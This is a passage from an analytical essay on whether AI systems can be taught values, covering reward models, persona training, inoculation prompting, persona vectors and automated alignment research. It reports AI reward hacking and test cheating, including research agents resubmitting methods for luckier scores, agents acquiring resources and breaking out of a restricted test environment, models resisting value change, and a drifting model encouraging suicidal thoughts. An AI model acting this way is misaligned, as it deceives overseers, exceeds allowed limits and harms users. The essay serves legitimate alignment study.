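The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. The evidence on premise 3 is mixed. A coding assistant can pursue one goal steadily through a long job, but the network behind it will help both the author of a spam filter and an advertiser trying to get past it. Even if premise 3 is true, the argument may fail because "teaching" a system values can mean shaping how it behaves, giving it knowledge of what people value, or bringing it to endorse reasons for valuing something.

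### What the wording assumes

A sentence presupposes whatever its speaker takes for granted without asserting it. Linguists usually test for this by negating the sentence and checking what it still implies. "Maria has stopped smoking" and "Maria hasn't stopped smoking" both suggest that Maria used to smoke, so her earlier smoking is a presupposition. Only the first sentence implies that she doesn't smoke now.

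"They taught the model honesty" implies that the model became honest, and "they failed to teach it honesty" implies that it didn't. Both sentences seem to presuppose a learner, something that could have become honest. This supports premise 1 a little but not premise 2, because "they failed to teach it French" also presupposes a learner, and nobody thinks that learning French takes a unified set of goals. "They taught it to care about honesty" implies that the model came to care, but the negated sentence doesn't, so at most the sentence presupposes that the learner could come to care.

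The assumption is also easy to cancel. "They didn't teach the stone honesty, because stones can't learn" makes sense. And "the gardener failed to teach the vine to climb" behaves much like the sentence about honesty, but nobody concludes that the vine has a mind. The gardener ties the vine to a trellis, cuts off the shoots that go the wrong way, and lets the rest grow. Most gardeners would call this "training" the vine, the same word developers use for what they do to a network. But a model can apply what it learned in training to requests it has never seen, while a vine that has grown up one trellis is no better at climbing the next.

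Perry (2023), a psychology researcher, similarly argues in *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea* that merely asking how to make AI benevolent ascribes agency to it that we don't have to give it. This is partly right, because "benevolent" means wishing others well, so a benevolent AI would have wishes. But the question assumes only that someone could make such an AI. Asking how to make AI safe doesn't assume even that, because something can be safe without having wishes, as a bridge can.

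Perry would rather build chatbots that help people understand themselves. In one example, Jimmy comes home in a bad mood and opens an interactive diary. It asks him what feels wrong, when he has felt like this before and what those occasions had in common. Over time he comes to see "I'm not worth people's time" as the product of a habit of thought rather than a fact. Perry says this chatbot is not an agent and doesn't need to know humanity's values, or even Jimmy's. But somebody still has to decide which of Jimmy's habits it should point out, and how it should respond if he says he wants to hurt himself. A system without goals can still treat people well or badly, so its developers have to attend to how it behaves.

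### Shaping behaviour

If teaching a system honesty only means getting it to behave honestly, premise 1 is false. A system can behave honestly without holding honesty as a value, which is why van Lier and colleagues separate aligned behaviour from shared values. In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière (2025) defines the alignment problem in terms of behaviour so that he can leave open whether having moral values requires beliefs, desires or self-awareness. His definition requires only that a system's behaviour can vary enough for steering it to make sense. A pocket calculator hardly qualifies, because correctness is the only human value we could want its answers to respect.

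Millière thinks that developers have so far shaped models' behaviour only superficially. Once a model has learned to refuse one kind of dangerous request, it usually refuses similar ones. But it may comply when a request sets two of its norms against each other, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. People face such conflicts too, as in the philosopher W. D. Ross's example of someone who can prevent a serious accident only by breaking a promise. We have some obligation to do each, but we can weigh them and conclude that we ought to prevent the accident. According to Millière, models don't weigh norms in this way, so they act on whichever disposition the wording of the request triggers more strongly. He cites research in which training of this kind mainly changed the first few words of a model's answers to sensitive requests, and in which further training on harmless examples could undo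 it.

People can also fail to stop and weigh their options. An employee in a hurry may hand over a password to a caller who claims to be a colleague with a deadline. But Millière argues that people, unlike models, can learn from such cases and can step back and deliberate. Even models that write out their reasoning before answering can fail to do so. When he tested DeepSeek's R1, one such model released in early 2025, it sometimes raised a safety concern in its reasoning and then gave the harmful answer anyway.

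That is good evidence that written deliberation need not control what a model does, though R1 is now an old model. The claim that training produces only shallow dispositions is harder to defend. Training GPT-4o on insecure code changed its behaviour in unrelated conversations, which should not have happened if training only attached responses to particular kinds of request. Developers can evidently change something more general, even if it is less than a capacity to deliberate.

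### Supplying knowledge of what people value

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks it is a mistake to put values into machines, because it is so hard to get them exactly right and getting them wrong could be catastrophic. *Human-Compatible AI*, by Gardels, prints this argument as Russell's reply to an essay about the difficulty of aligning AI with human values when people disagree about them. Russell wants machines to learn to predict which life each person would prefer, and to treat those predictions as uncertain. In principle, a machine could keep a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth. He uses "value" as economists do, to mean the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise", and he wants machines both to bring him the right pizza and to avoid accidentally destroying the human race.

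Premise 1 fails for this kind of teaching too. An anthropologist can learn which foods a community forbids and still eat them. But fraudsters also know what people value and use it to cheat them, so a machine's knowledge of our values is useful to us only if the machine uses it on our behalf. Russell's machine therefore needs at least one aim, to act on people's preferences, and its designers have to supply that aim.

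They also have to decide how much each person counts. Russell gives the example of a simple AI that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that is often used to defend this approach. Suppose that the AI and all the people satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody else does. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

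$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

Suppose a loud party would make Ana 5 units better off and her neighbour Ben 3 units worse off. With equal weights the total is 2, so the AI helps Ana with her party. If Ben's weight is twice Ana's, the total is −1 and it doesn't. The AI can't work out which weights to use by learning more about what Ana and Ben want. Harsanyi argued for equal weights, on the grounds that a fair judge would not know which of the people they were going to be. Russell accepts that someone has to make such trade-offs, and adds that your right to life always outweighs another person's religious belief that they must kill you. Most of us would agree, but this is a value judgement that somebody would have to build into the AI.

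Another difficulty is how a machine would learn the preferences. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes people and infers their goals. Researchers have used it to teach machines to play video games. Mitchell doubts that it would work for values like truthfulness, since we sometimes want an assistant to withhold the truth to protect someone's privacy or avoid insulting them. She argues that machines would first have to grasp humanlike concepts, which she has called AI's most important open problem.

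That objection is much weaker now, because language models routinely handle such distinctions. Carlsmith points out that pre-training gives a model concepts like honesty and helpfulness very early, which makes its motives more likely to involve them. Evolution, by contrast, could not have made early humans care about their reproductive fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. A model can still understand honesty without being honest, as the fraudster example shows.

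There is also a purely logical problem with learning preferences by watching. Researchers often assume that a person's chance of choosing an option $c$ depends on its utility as follows:

$$P(c) \propto e^{\beta U(c)}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks what they prefer. At 0 the choices are random, and at high values the person nearly always picks the option they prefer. If tea has a utility of 1, coffee a utility of 0, and $\beta$ is 1, the person chooses tea about 73% of the time. Now suppose tea has a utility of −1, so the person prefers coffee, but $\beta$ is also −1, so they tend to choose what they like less. The two minus signs cancel, and the formula again gives tea 73% of the time. The second explanation is silly, but we can't rule it out from the choices alone. According to a result that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, favouring simpler explanations doesn't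 help either.

LaCroix (2024) argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that robust value alignment is impossible without communication in language. He treats alignment as a case of the principal-agent problem from economics, which can arise whenever one party acts on another's behalf. He thinks such problems come more from missing information than from conflicting aims. Suppose two people win a prize if the second guesses which number from one to ten the first has chosen. They want the same thing, but they will lose nine times out of ten unless the first can say the number. Conversely, an employer with complete information about an employee could write a contract that led the employee to do just what the employer wanted, even if their aims conflicted.

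The guessing game is convincing, but the contract is less convincing for a very powerful AI. A contract works only if the employer can enforce it and the other party has something to gain or lose. If an AI had conflicting aims and could ignore any penalty, knowing everything about the AI would not be enough to control it.

LaCroix doubted that the language models of 2024 met his condition, partly because he accepted that they learn form without meaning. But he allowed that a merely functional understanding of language might be enough to solve some alignment problems. A coding assistant that asks whether speed or readability matters more, and then acts on the answer, has learned something about what the programmer values without needing values of its own.

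### Norms for a role

An AI system sometimes shouldn't do what people prefer. For example, a good tutor won't write a student's essay, even if the student wants that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles, and that the people affected should negotiate those norms. They think developers already do something like this but describe it as alignment with preferences. People who rate answers in training usually judge how well an answer follows the instructions or whether it is harmful, rather than saying what they would like for themselves. The model can learn a standard from these judgements.

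Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modeling a general AI assistant on the ideal of a good human assistant. Such an assistant doesn't claim to know the best option when a choice is hard. It puts a person's values ahead of a passing request and may refuse to help harm others. These norms need not produce a single ranking of all outcomes. A system could have consistent preferences within each job without having a consistent set that covers every job, which is less unity than premise 2 requires.

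People can also follow the norms of a role without sharing the aims it serves. A defence lawyer may argue well for a client she privately hopes will lose. But she has reasons to stay in the role, such as her pay, her reputation and her belief in fair trials. A system with no goals might stay in its role because it has no reason to leave, but a system whose goals conflict with its role will need some motive to stay in it.

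### Bringing a learner to endorse reasons

The most demanding kind of teaching gives the learner such a motive. Parents who teach a child honesty hope the child will come to see why lying is wrong and will be honest when nobody is checking. Here premise 2 is more doubtful than premise 1, which is true almost by definition because someone who endorses honesty for good reasons holds it as a value.

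People with conflicting aims still hold values, so holding values can't require perfect unity. Chai and Railton go further and point to corporations, which we hold to legal and ethical standards although they have no unified psyche or moral emotions. It is enough that they can pursue goals, follow or break norms, and gain or lose as a result. The comparison shows that something can be answerable to norms without a single self, but not that it can be answerable without goals. A corporation also has a board to settle its internal conflicts. A weaker version of premise 2 therefore seems right, in which a learner must be able to weigh reasons and then keep to its conclusion when circumstances change. If Millière is right about current models, they don't meet even this standard, and nobody has yet taught one values in this sense.

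Chai and Railton think that defining alignment as obedience to whoever controls the system is authoritarian, and also unsafe, because that person may be malicious. From the age of three or four, children in many cultures begin to resist adults' requests that seem harmful or unfair to them, and a child who obeyed every adult would be in danger from some of them. Chai and Railton want AI agents to have a similar independence, along with self-control based on widely shared ethical principles. They think no list of rules could provide this, so AI agents will need an "upbringing" with practice in real situations. They admit that children start with social dispositions that evolution favoured and that AI systems lack.

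Chai and Railton argue that an AI agent would care about these principles because it will need freedom, security and resources to pursue its goals, as people do. It would therefore benefit from rules against coercion and deception, and it would have its own reasons to stop a superintelligence from dominating everyone. This argument depends on goals the agent already has, so it would give a system without goals no reason to cooperate. It also works less well for stronger agents, because an agent that expects to dominate has little to gain from rules against domination.

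Mitchell is more sceptical, but she also arrives at the idea of an upbringing. She sees no support in psychology or neuroscience for the idea that a system could become superintelligent first and have its goals inserted afterwards. Human intelligence develops together with our goals, our sense of self and our culture, and she thinks a generally intelligent AI's goals would probably have to develop in a similar way. Her argument counts against installing values, but if anything it makes teaching them more important. Current models only partly fit her picture. They absorb a great deal of human culture in pre-training, but in Nguyen's coin-flip tests the preference for harmless tasks rose sharply at one stage of post-training, which looks more like installation than gradual development.

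Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, thinks a real agent could refuse to learn. Like the enactivists, he holds that only systems that maintain themselves have goals of their own. Unlike a tool, which carries out commands automatically, an agent decides whether to carry them out based on its own needs, so we would have to negotiate with it as we do with people and animals. Bruiger considers it safer to build specialised tools, an approach he credits to the researcher Eric Drexler. Drexler accepts that AI systems could be like us, but objects to the "unconditional" anthropomorphism of assuming that any sufficiently capable problem solver must resemble an animal.

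Drexler's warning is reasonable, but Bruiger's division between tools and agents is too sharp. Dogs maintain themselves, yet we teach them, and guide dogs learn to disobey a command that would lead their owner into traffic. Bruiger also expected a system that doesn't maintain itself not to try to survive or gather resources unless someone told it to. That is hard to reconcile with reports that AI agents within OpenAI acquired resources and internet access in 2026, since those agents did not maintain themselves as organisms do.

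### Learners with goals already

In the argument at the start of this section, having goals qualifies a system to learn values. But goals can also hinder that learning, as with Bostrom's paperclip maker. Carlsmith describes a more general worry, that accepting correction may be an unnatural state for an advanced mind. Intelligent, self-aware beings may have a strong tendency to act independently, and may not want to serve someone else's will forever. He regards this worry as a restatement of the concern about instrumental convergence, so it shouldn't count as additional evidence.

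A system with no goals would not resist being taught values, but it also would not resist later attempts to change them. Training GPT-4o on insecure code undid some of its good behaviour, and the right prompt can make some chatbots behave like villains. Developers would like a system's values to be easy to change until they are right and hard to change afterwards, but they may not be able to tell when the values are right.

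Some settled goals make an agent easier to teach. A doctor can persuade a smoker to quit by talking about the grandchildren the smoker hopes to see grow up, but would have nothing to appeal to in someone who wanted nothing. An assistant that wanted to help its users would have a reason to welcome being told that its advice was bad. But developers would need to know which goals a system has before they could count on its cooperation.

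### How human the motives have to be

If a system does need motives, they may not have to be much like ours. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that training will produce a tangle of alien drives that only happens to lead to good behaviour there, and that a superintelligence with such drives would create a world that humans find worthless. Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that AI motives will be alien. He also accepts that an AI would need almost exactly the right values if it were to shape the whole future without accepting correction, but he doesn't think anyone should build such an AI. In his view, an AI that safely follows instructions mainly needs motives that lead it to reject certain actions, such as lying to its developers or resisting shutdown.

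To show why these motives could be slightly wrong, he imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that leads to the same behaviour in training but differs from honesty in some other cases. The second AI is not necessarily dangerous, because the two concepts may also agree in the cases that matter. Two people can disagree about whether a far-fetched trick counts as dishonest and still both be trustworthy. Similarly, a program that recognises cats by features no human would use can still identify most photographs of cats correctly.

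Carlsmith suspects that making the most catlike image possible requires a more exact concept of a cat than recognising one in an unusual photograph. An AI that wanted to fill the future with something valuable would be doing a task like making the image, while an honest AI's task would be more like recognising the cat, since it would check whether an action is acceptable before proceeding.

This is persuasive as long as the AI isn't looking for ways around its own standards. Suppose that schmonesty wrongly permits one dishonest plan in a thousand. An AI that considers a few ordinary plans a day will seldom come across one, but an AI that searches a million dishonest plans for ones its standards allow will find about a thousand. Carlsmith considers this problem, which AI safety researchers call the "nearest unblocked neighbour", one of the two biggest for his approach. The other is how much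 weight the AI should give honesty. With too little, it will lie when enough is at stake, and with too much it may become so worried about saying anything false that it is useless.

Carlsmith's honest AI is also a counterexample to premise 2, if "unified" means maximising one fixed utility function. It checks whether an action is a lie, and it won't lie now even to prevent itself from telling five lies later. If we described it as trying to minimise its lies, we would predict the wrong choice. Carlsmith suggests we could describe it as having a new utility function at each moment, about lying at that moment. Most people would call it honest. Somebody could have taught it that value, even though it would have no single outcome that it was always working towards.

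He recommends training AIs on one range of situations and studying how they behave in others, as researchers already do with image classifiers. He is fairly optimistic about this, but only on the assumption that the AI's good behaviour isn't meant to mislead its trainers, which is not a concern with image classifiers.

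## What each view implies for alignment methods

Developers can use an alignment method without a theory of agency, but every method relies on an assumption about the system. Rewarding good answers works best if a system that answers well in training also acts well elsewhere. Writing a character for a model to play works only if the model stays in character. People who disagree about what an AI system is therefore expect different methods to fail, and in different ways.

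### Learning from human choices

A common way to give a model standards is to have people compare its answers. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. From many thousands of these choices, developers train a second network, called a reward model, to give any answer a score. If answers $a$ and $b$ have the scores $r(a)$ and $r(b)$, the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer $a$ with probability

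$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. This is the formula from the tea and coffee example, with $\beta$ set to 1. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

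Reinforcement learning comes next. The main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model may stumble on strange text that the reward model overrates, so developers usually subtract a penalty for straying too far from what the model would have written before. The algorithm then tries to maximise the average of

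$$r(y) - \lambda \ln \frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

where $p_0(y)$ is the probability that the model originally gave to answer $y$, $p(y)$ is the probability it gives now, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are the only possible answers, that they start out equally likely, and that $a$ scores 1 higher. If $\lambda$ is 1, the model ends up giving answer $a$ 73% of the time, exactly as often as raters preferred it. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the figure is 88%, and if $\lambda$ is 0.1, the model practically always gives $a$. So training can turn a preference that a quarter of the raters' choices went against into something the model does every time.

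The method assumes that the raters' choices fit a single ranking, because each answer gets only one score. If the raters' votes formed a cycle, as the three assistants' votes did over the rewrite, the patch and the library, the reward model could do no better than score all three equally. It would then predict an even split in every comparison, even though two out of three raters agree. But human preferences seldom form cycles, so this is probably a small problem in practice.

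The method does not assume that the model has goals, and it doesn't necessarily give the model the goal of earning reward. In a simple version of the algorithm, training pushes the model towards or away from each answer in proportion to that answer's reward minus the average reward. If one answer earns 2 and another earns 1, the pushes are +0.5 and -0.5. Subtracting 10 from every reward would make both rewards negative but leave the pushes unchanged, so training would produce the same model. Yet a system that wanted to collect as much reward as possible would now have a reason to avoid questions altogether. Similarly, training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play. Drexler makes a related point in *The Resource Frame* (2026), where he says that rewards don't add up to utilities.

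Reward could still become the model's goal. A model that understood how its developers score it could do well on many tasks by working out what would score highest, and training would strengthen this approach wherever it did better than honest work. People who expect capable AI to pursue goals coherently worry about this goal and any other that happens to produce good answers in training. Raters see only the answers, so they can't tell these goals apart. If the worry is justified, reward learning could appear to work until the system no longer needed anyone's approval.

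Reward learning can do harm even if the model has no goals, because the model will still produce whatever pleased the raters, including in cases where the raters were wrong. Drexler thinks this kind of harm is the main danger. He compares AI development to breeding domestic animals, since both select for what people find useful and pleasant. Social media algorithms held users' attention and harmed them in the process, though hardly anyone thinks the algorithms had goals.

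### Writing a character

According to the persona selection model, a training example matters mainly for what it suggests about the Assistant. Suppose a company doesn't want a chatbot to reveal its instructions. The chatbot could say that it doesn't know the instructions, or that it can't reveal them. A rater who checked only for leaks would score the two replies equally, but Marks and colleagues expect them to have different effects, because the first is a lie and training on it would make the model more likely to play a character who lies.

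Marks and colleagues also want developers to provide better examples of AI for the Assistant to resemble. Fiction has many AIs that kill people but very few that are comfortable with being switched off, having no lasting memory, or working alongside thousands of copies of themselves. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have, is partly an attempt to fill this gap. Marks and colleagues think of it as describing a new kind of character, which post-training then draws out.

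In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether role models help. They trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and varied only the training text about AI. For two models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and behaved well or badly. They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own.

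| Text about AI in the training data | Bad choices in scenarios that the documents covered | Bad choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The last column is the better evidence, since the documents nearly gave away the answers to the first set of scenarios. The benefit also remained after post-training. When the researchers told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good role models chose badly 9% of the time, while the model trained with ordinary text did so 34% of the time. Developers may not have to start from scratch, because adding the documents only in the last tenth of the base model's training gave most of the benefit.

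After post-training, however, the model whose training data included documents about badly behaved AIs behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that the documents made bad behaviour easier to identify and remove during post-training. Some other ways of adding such documents did cause lasting harm. So it seems safer to conclude that good examples help than that bad ones hurt.

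Choosing between two written options is also very different from behaving well throughout a long task. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes mixed evidence from other studies that add such documents late in a base model's training. In one, documents about a constitution improved behaviour on new agentic tasks, and the improvement could survive later reinforcement learning. In another, by Korbak and colleagues, the effects tended to disappear when the model learned to reason, and there was no clear improvement on more realistic tests. We should expect the method to fail in roughly the second way if a model's character is only a surface habit, or if heavy reinforcement learning replaces it.

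### Inoculation prompting

Developers sometimes have to train a model on examples they know are bad, for instance because it was rewarded for cheating in some of them. Inoculation prompting changes the prompts in these examples so that the user asks for the bad behaviour. Marks and colleagues compare this to a school play, where a child praised for playing a bully learns to act, whereas a child praised for real bullying learns to be a bully.

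Two groups published tests of the method in October 2025, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on programs that passed the one test the model could see by storing the expected answer. Training on these examples normally taught the model to cheat. The researchers then added an instruction to each example, such as a request for code that works only on the given test. When they removed the instruction after training, the model cheated less and solved more problems than it did when trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, it solved more problems than it had before training, even though every training example was a cheat. It had apparently learned how to write Python from the examples without learning to cheat.

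In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When each training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and hardly used them. Adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three training datasets, one of which only expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

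Inoculation prompting is weaker evidence that training selects a character than it seems, because Tan and colleagues have a simpler explanation. They propose that the instruction makes the training examples less surprising to the model. In ordinary training, the pull on a model towards an answer it already gives probability $p$ is roughly proportional to $1-p$. If the model gives Spanish a probability of 1%, the pull is 0.99. If the instruction raises that probability to 90%, the pull is only 0.1, so the weights change less. This would work even for a model that represented no characters, and speaking Spanish has little to do with bad character.

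The evidence for the simpler explanation is also imperfect. In four of the five cases Wichers and colleagues examined, instructions that made the model misbehave more before training tended to work better as inoculations, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, the instructions worked even though none of them made the model cheat before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often fail to bring out the unwanted trait, perhaps because the model refuses.

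Developers need to know which behaviour they want to prevent before they can write the instruction, and small changes in wording can matter. In one experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Some prompts may also still trigger the bad behaviour after training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models exploited a loophole almost every time during reinforcement learning with the instruction and hardly ever once the instruction was removed, so the cheating had become tied to the prompt. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write insecure code", which was not used in training, could still bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model.

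### A belief that did not carry over

It would be useful to inoculate a model before any training that its developers don't control, especially if the model might resist it. There is evidence that a model may act to preserve its existing values during training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to inoculate a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by training it on about 56,000 synthetic articles. The articles explained that cheating on tests is compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and repair faults. The model adopted this idea, defended it in debates and judged its own cheating more favourably.

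The researchers then gave the model 103 programming problems with faulty tests, so that reinforcement learning would teach it to cheat. They scored its misalignment afterwards by averaging ten measures, including whether it would frame a colleague for a financial violation. Models that learned to cheat without any preparation scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that had read the articles became more misaligned, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55. Inoculation prompts with much the same message kept the score close to that of models that never learned to cheat.

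This result fits poorly with the persona selection model, which treats statements about the Assistant as evidence about its character. Marks and colleagues cite a case in which such statements did change a model's behavior. Researchers trained a model on sentences saying that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, and the model answered in German when told it was Pangolin. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and being untrustworthy. Their control experiment supports this, because articles that linked cheating to particular ethical opinions did lead the cheating models to adopt those opinions.

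A defender of the persona view could reply that the articles and the prompt are different kinds of evidence. If a shop assistant takes goods past the till because the manager wanted to test the alarm, we learn nothing bad about the assistant. If the assistant has merely read a lot of writing that praises shoplifting, we may think worse of them. This reply is reasonable, but it explains the result only after the fact. Whichever explanation is right, developers who rely on a constitution can't check that it has worked just by asking the model whether it agrees with the constitution.

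### Measuring and steering traits

Researchers can also look for character traits inside the network, as a representational realist would recommend. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how. At each step, part of the network's activity is a long list of numbers. The researchers record it while the model gives flattering answers and again while it gives frank ones, and subtract one average from the other:

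$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{flattering}} - \bar{h}_{\text{frank}}$$

A persona vector is a direction in a network's activity that corresponds to a trait such as flattery. Researchers can measure how far the model's activity has moved in that direction, or push it further by adding some of the vector. Adding the vector for evil made the model talk about unethical acts, so these directions affect behaviour.

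Subtracting a bad trait's persona vector after training reduced the trait but also made the model less capable. Adding the vector during training worked better. This resembles inoculation prompting. If the researchers supply the trait during training, the weights don't have to change to produce it, and the researchers stop supplying it when training ends. Researchers can also use persona vectors to identify harmful data before training. Some of the data identified this way was not obviously harmful to human readers, such as answers to vague questions, which encouraged the model to make things up.

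Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant character in the internal activity of three open models. They had the models play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and answer 240 questions meant to bring out the differences between the roles. The Assistant axis is a model's average activity when it behaves normally minus its average activity when it plays these roles. Consultants and reviewers lie near the Assistant's end, and ghosts and bards lie near the other. Much of the axis already exists in base models, where pushing their activity towards the Assistant's end produces helpful human characters.

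In simulated conversations about coding and writing, the models stayed near the Assistant's end. They drifted away when users described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation with a distressed user, a drifting Llama model ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. To prevent this, Lu and colleagues set a minimum $\tau$ for the model's position on the axis. If $h$ is the network's activity at some layer and $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, they replace $h$ with

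$$h + \max(\tau - h \cdot v,\ 0)\,v$$

If the minimum is 5 and the model has drifted to 3, the formula moves it back to 5. If the model is at 7, nothing changes. Applying the formula at several layers cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without making two of the models less capable. The test prompts told a model to play a harmful character. They had originally worked at least 65% of the time, so more than a quarter of them must still have worked.

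The method assumes that a model misbehaves because it has left the Assistant character. That is often true, but an angel persona and a demon persona are about equally far from the Assistant, and only the demon is much of a danger. The more serious problem is that the Assistant may do wrong while fully in character. Coding conversations keep a model near the Assistant end of the axis, so a model that deletes a failing test might look normal there. And if the network had aims of its own and played the Assistant only when doing so served those aims, keeping it in character would help only while the character controlled what it did.

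Marks and colleagues are more optimistic about looking inside models in general. They expect dangerous traits to resemble human ones, such as ambition, paranoia and resentment, which researchers can learn to recognise from how the network responds to ordinary stories. But if training produces motives with no human counterpart, researchers won't know which stories to compare.

### Systems without lasting goals

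Developers may be able to avoid giving an AI system lasting goals. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected that studies of very advanced AI usually picture a mind with a utility function, and proposed thinking of AI systems as providers of services instead. A translation service, for example, is finished once it has translated a document. In his view, developers could build agents but wouldn't need them to have very capable AI. In a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith distinguishes shaping how an AI evaluates its options from limiting which options it has, and Drexler's approach does some of both.

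Large projects would work much as they do in organisations today. Some AI systems would draft alternative plans, others would criticise them, and people would choose one. Other systems would each carry out part of the chosen plan, with limited authority and resources, and others would check the results. Comparing several independent plans would also reduce some of the random variation between attempts. Drexler doesn't think this requires a self that persists from one job to the next. Many copies of a model can share what each has learned, so the knowledge lasts after the individual copies are gone.

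He argues that his opponents carry the heavier burden of proof, because they must show that every sufficiently capable AI will become a dangerous agent, while he has to show only that some designs will not. This is right as a reply to the claim that disaster is inevitable. But it gives little reassurance about what companies will build, since an owner who wants an AI to make money unsupervised will not settle for a set of services.

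Shea reaches a similar recommendation from his view of purposes. He describes developing AI with purposes of its own as one path among several. If we recognise this, we can choose instead to develop AI systems as increasingly powerful tools and keep living things as the only source of purpose. Shea also says that engineers must build in unity of purpose, which suggests that making a model cleverer won't be enough to create a unified agent.

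Customers want AI that can do long jobs, which need unity of purpose. Splitting such a job up is possible but slow. Suppose a job would take a person 27 hours and an AI system works five times as fast, so it needs about five and a half hours. If the developers divide the job among nine services and somebody spends twenty minutes checking each, the checks add three hours. As the system becomes faster, waiting for people takes up a larger share of the time, and dropping the checks becomes more tempting.

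Long autonomous tasks don't entirely rule out Drexler's approach, because they require a system to keep a goal only until the task ends, not to carry it into the next one. But a system can do a lot of damage while pursuing a temporary goal. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a test of limited length, and their test environment was supposed to restrict what they could reach. Limits on a system's authority and resources therefore matter more than how long its goal lasts, and they have to hold even when the system is good at finding ways around them.

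### Fixing faults that tests can measure

A developer could also set aside the question of a model's goals, if it has any, measure what it does wrong, and train it until it stops. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do this work. The researchers chose ten faults with existing tests, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and reward hacking, and assigned five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to each. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and applied it to a small open model for about half an hour on a single chip. It then saw the model's scores and tried again, repeating the process for up to 48 hours.

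For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one the method had closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed three quarters of the gap to 1.0. Each fault had three to five tests, and its overall score was the geometric mean of their results. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third therefore scored 0, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 53%. This forced the agents to change the behaviour more generally. In a separate experiment, improving on only one test did not generalise.

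The agents found methods that worked for all ten faults, including on unseen tests and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers compared these methods with ideas from 28 people who had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety and up to eight hours each for the task. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that people had worked on. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favors the agents, because the people submitted an idea once and could not revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

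In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 but had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on an audit of all ten faults to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. It used about 2,400 examples, whereas the developers of Llama 2-Chat collected over 1.4 million human preference comparisons.

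None of this required a view about whether the models had goals. To reduce flattery, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, without anyone needing to ask why it had flattered people before. Someone who thinks language models have no aims should find this the most sensible method. Someone who thinks they may be hiding their aims has reason to doubt it, because it depends on the fault showing up when someone tests for it. Chen and colleagues used audits with long, varied conversations as a further check, but they did not test whether the improvements last through heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also acknowledge that some dangerous faults may be too new or too rare to have a test.

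The agents doing the research also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The researchers did not report any result obtained by cheating. The cheating undermines any simple contrast between services and agents. Each attempt began in a fresh session, connected to the last only by a file of notes, which is close to what Drexler recommends. But the setup kept the goal of a high score from one session to the next, and some sessions cheated to achieve it.

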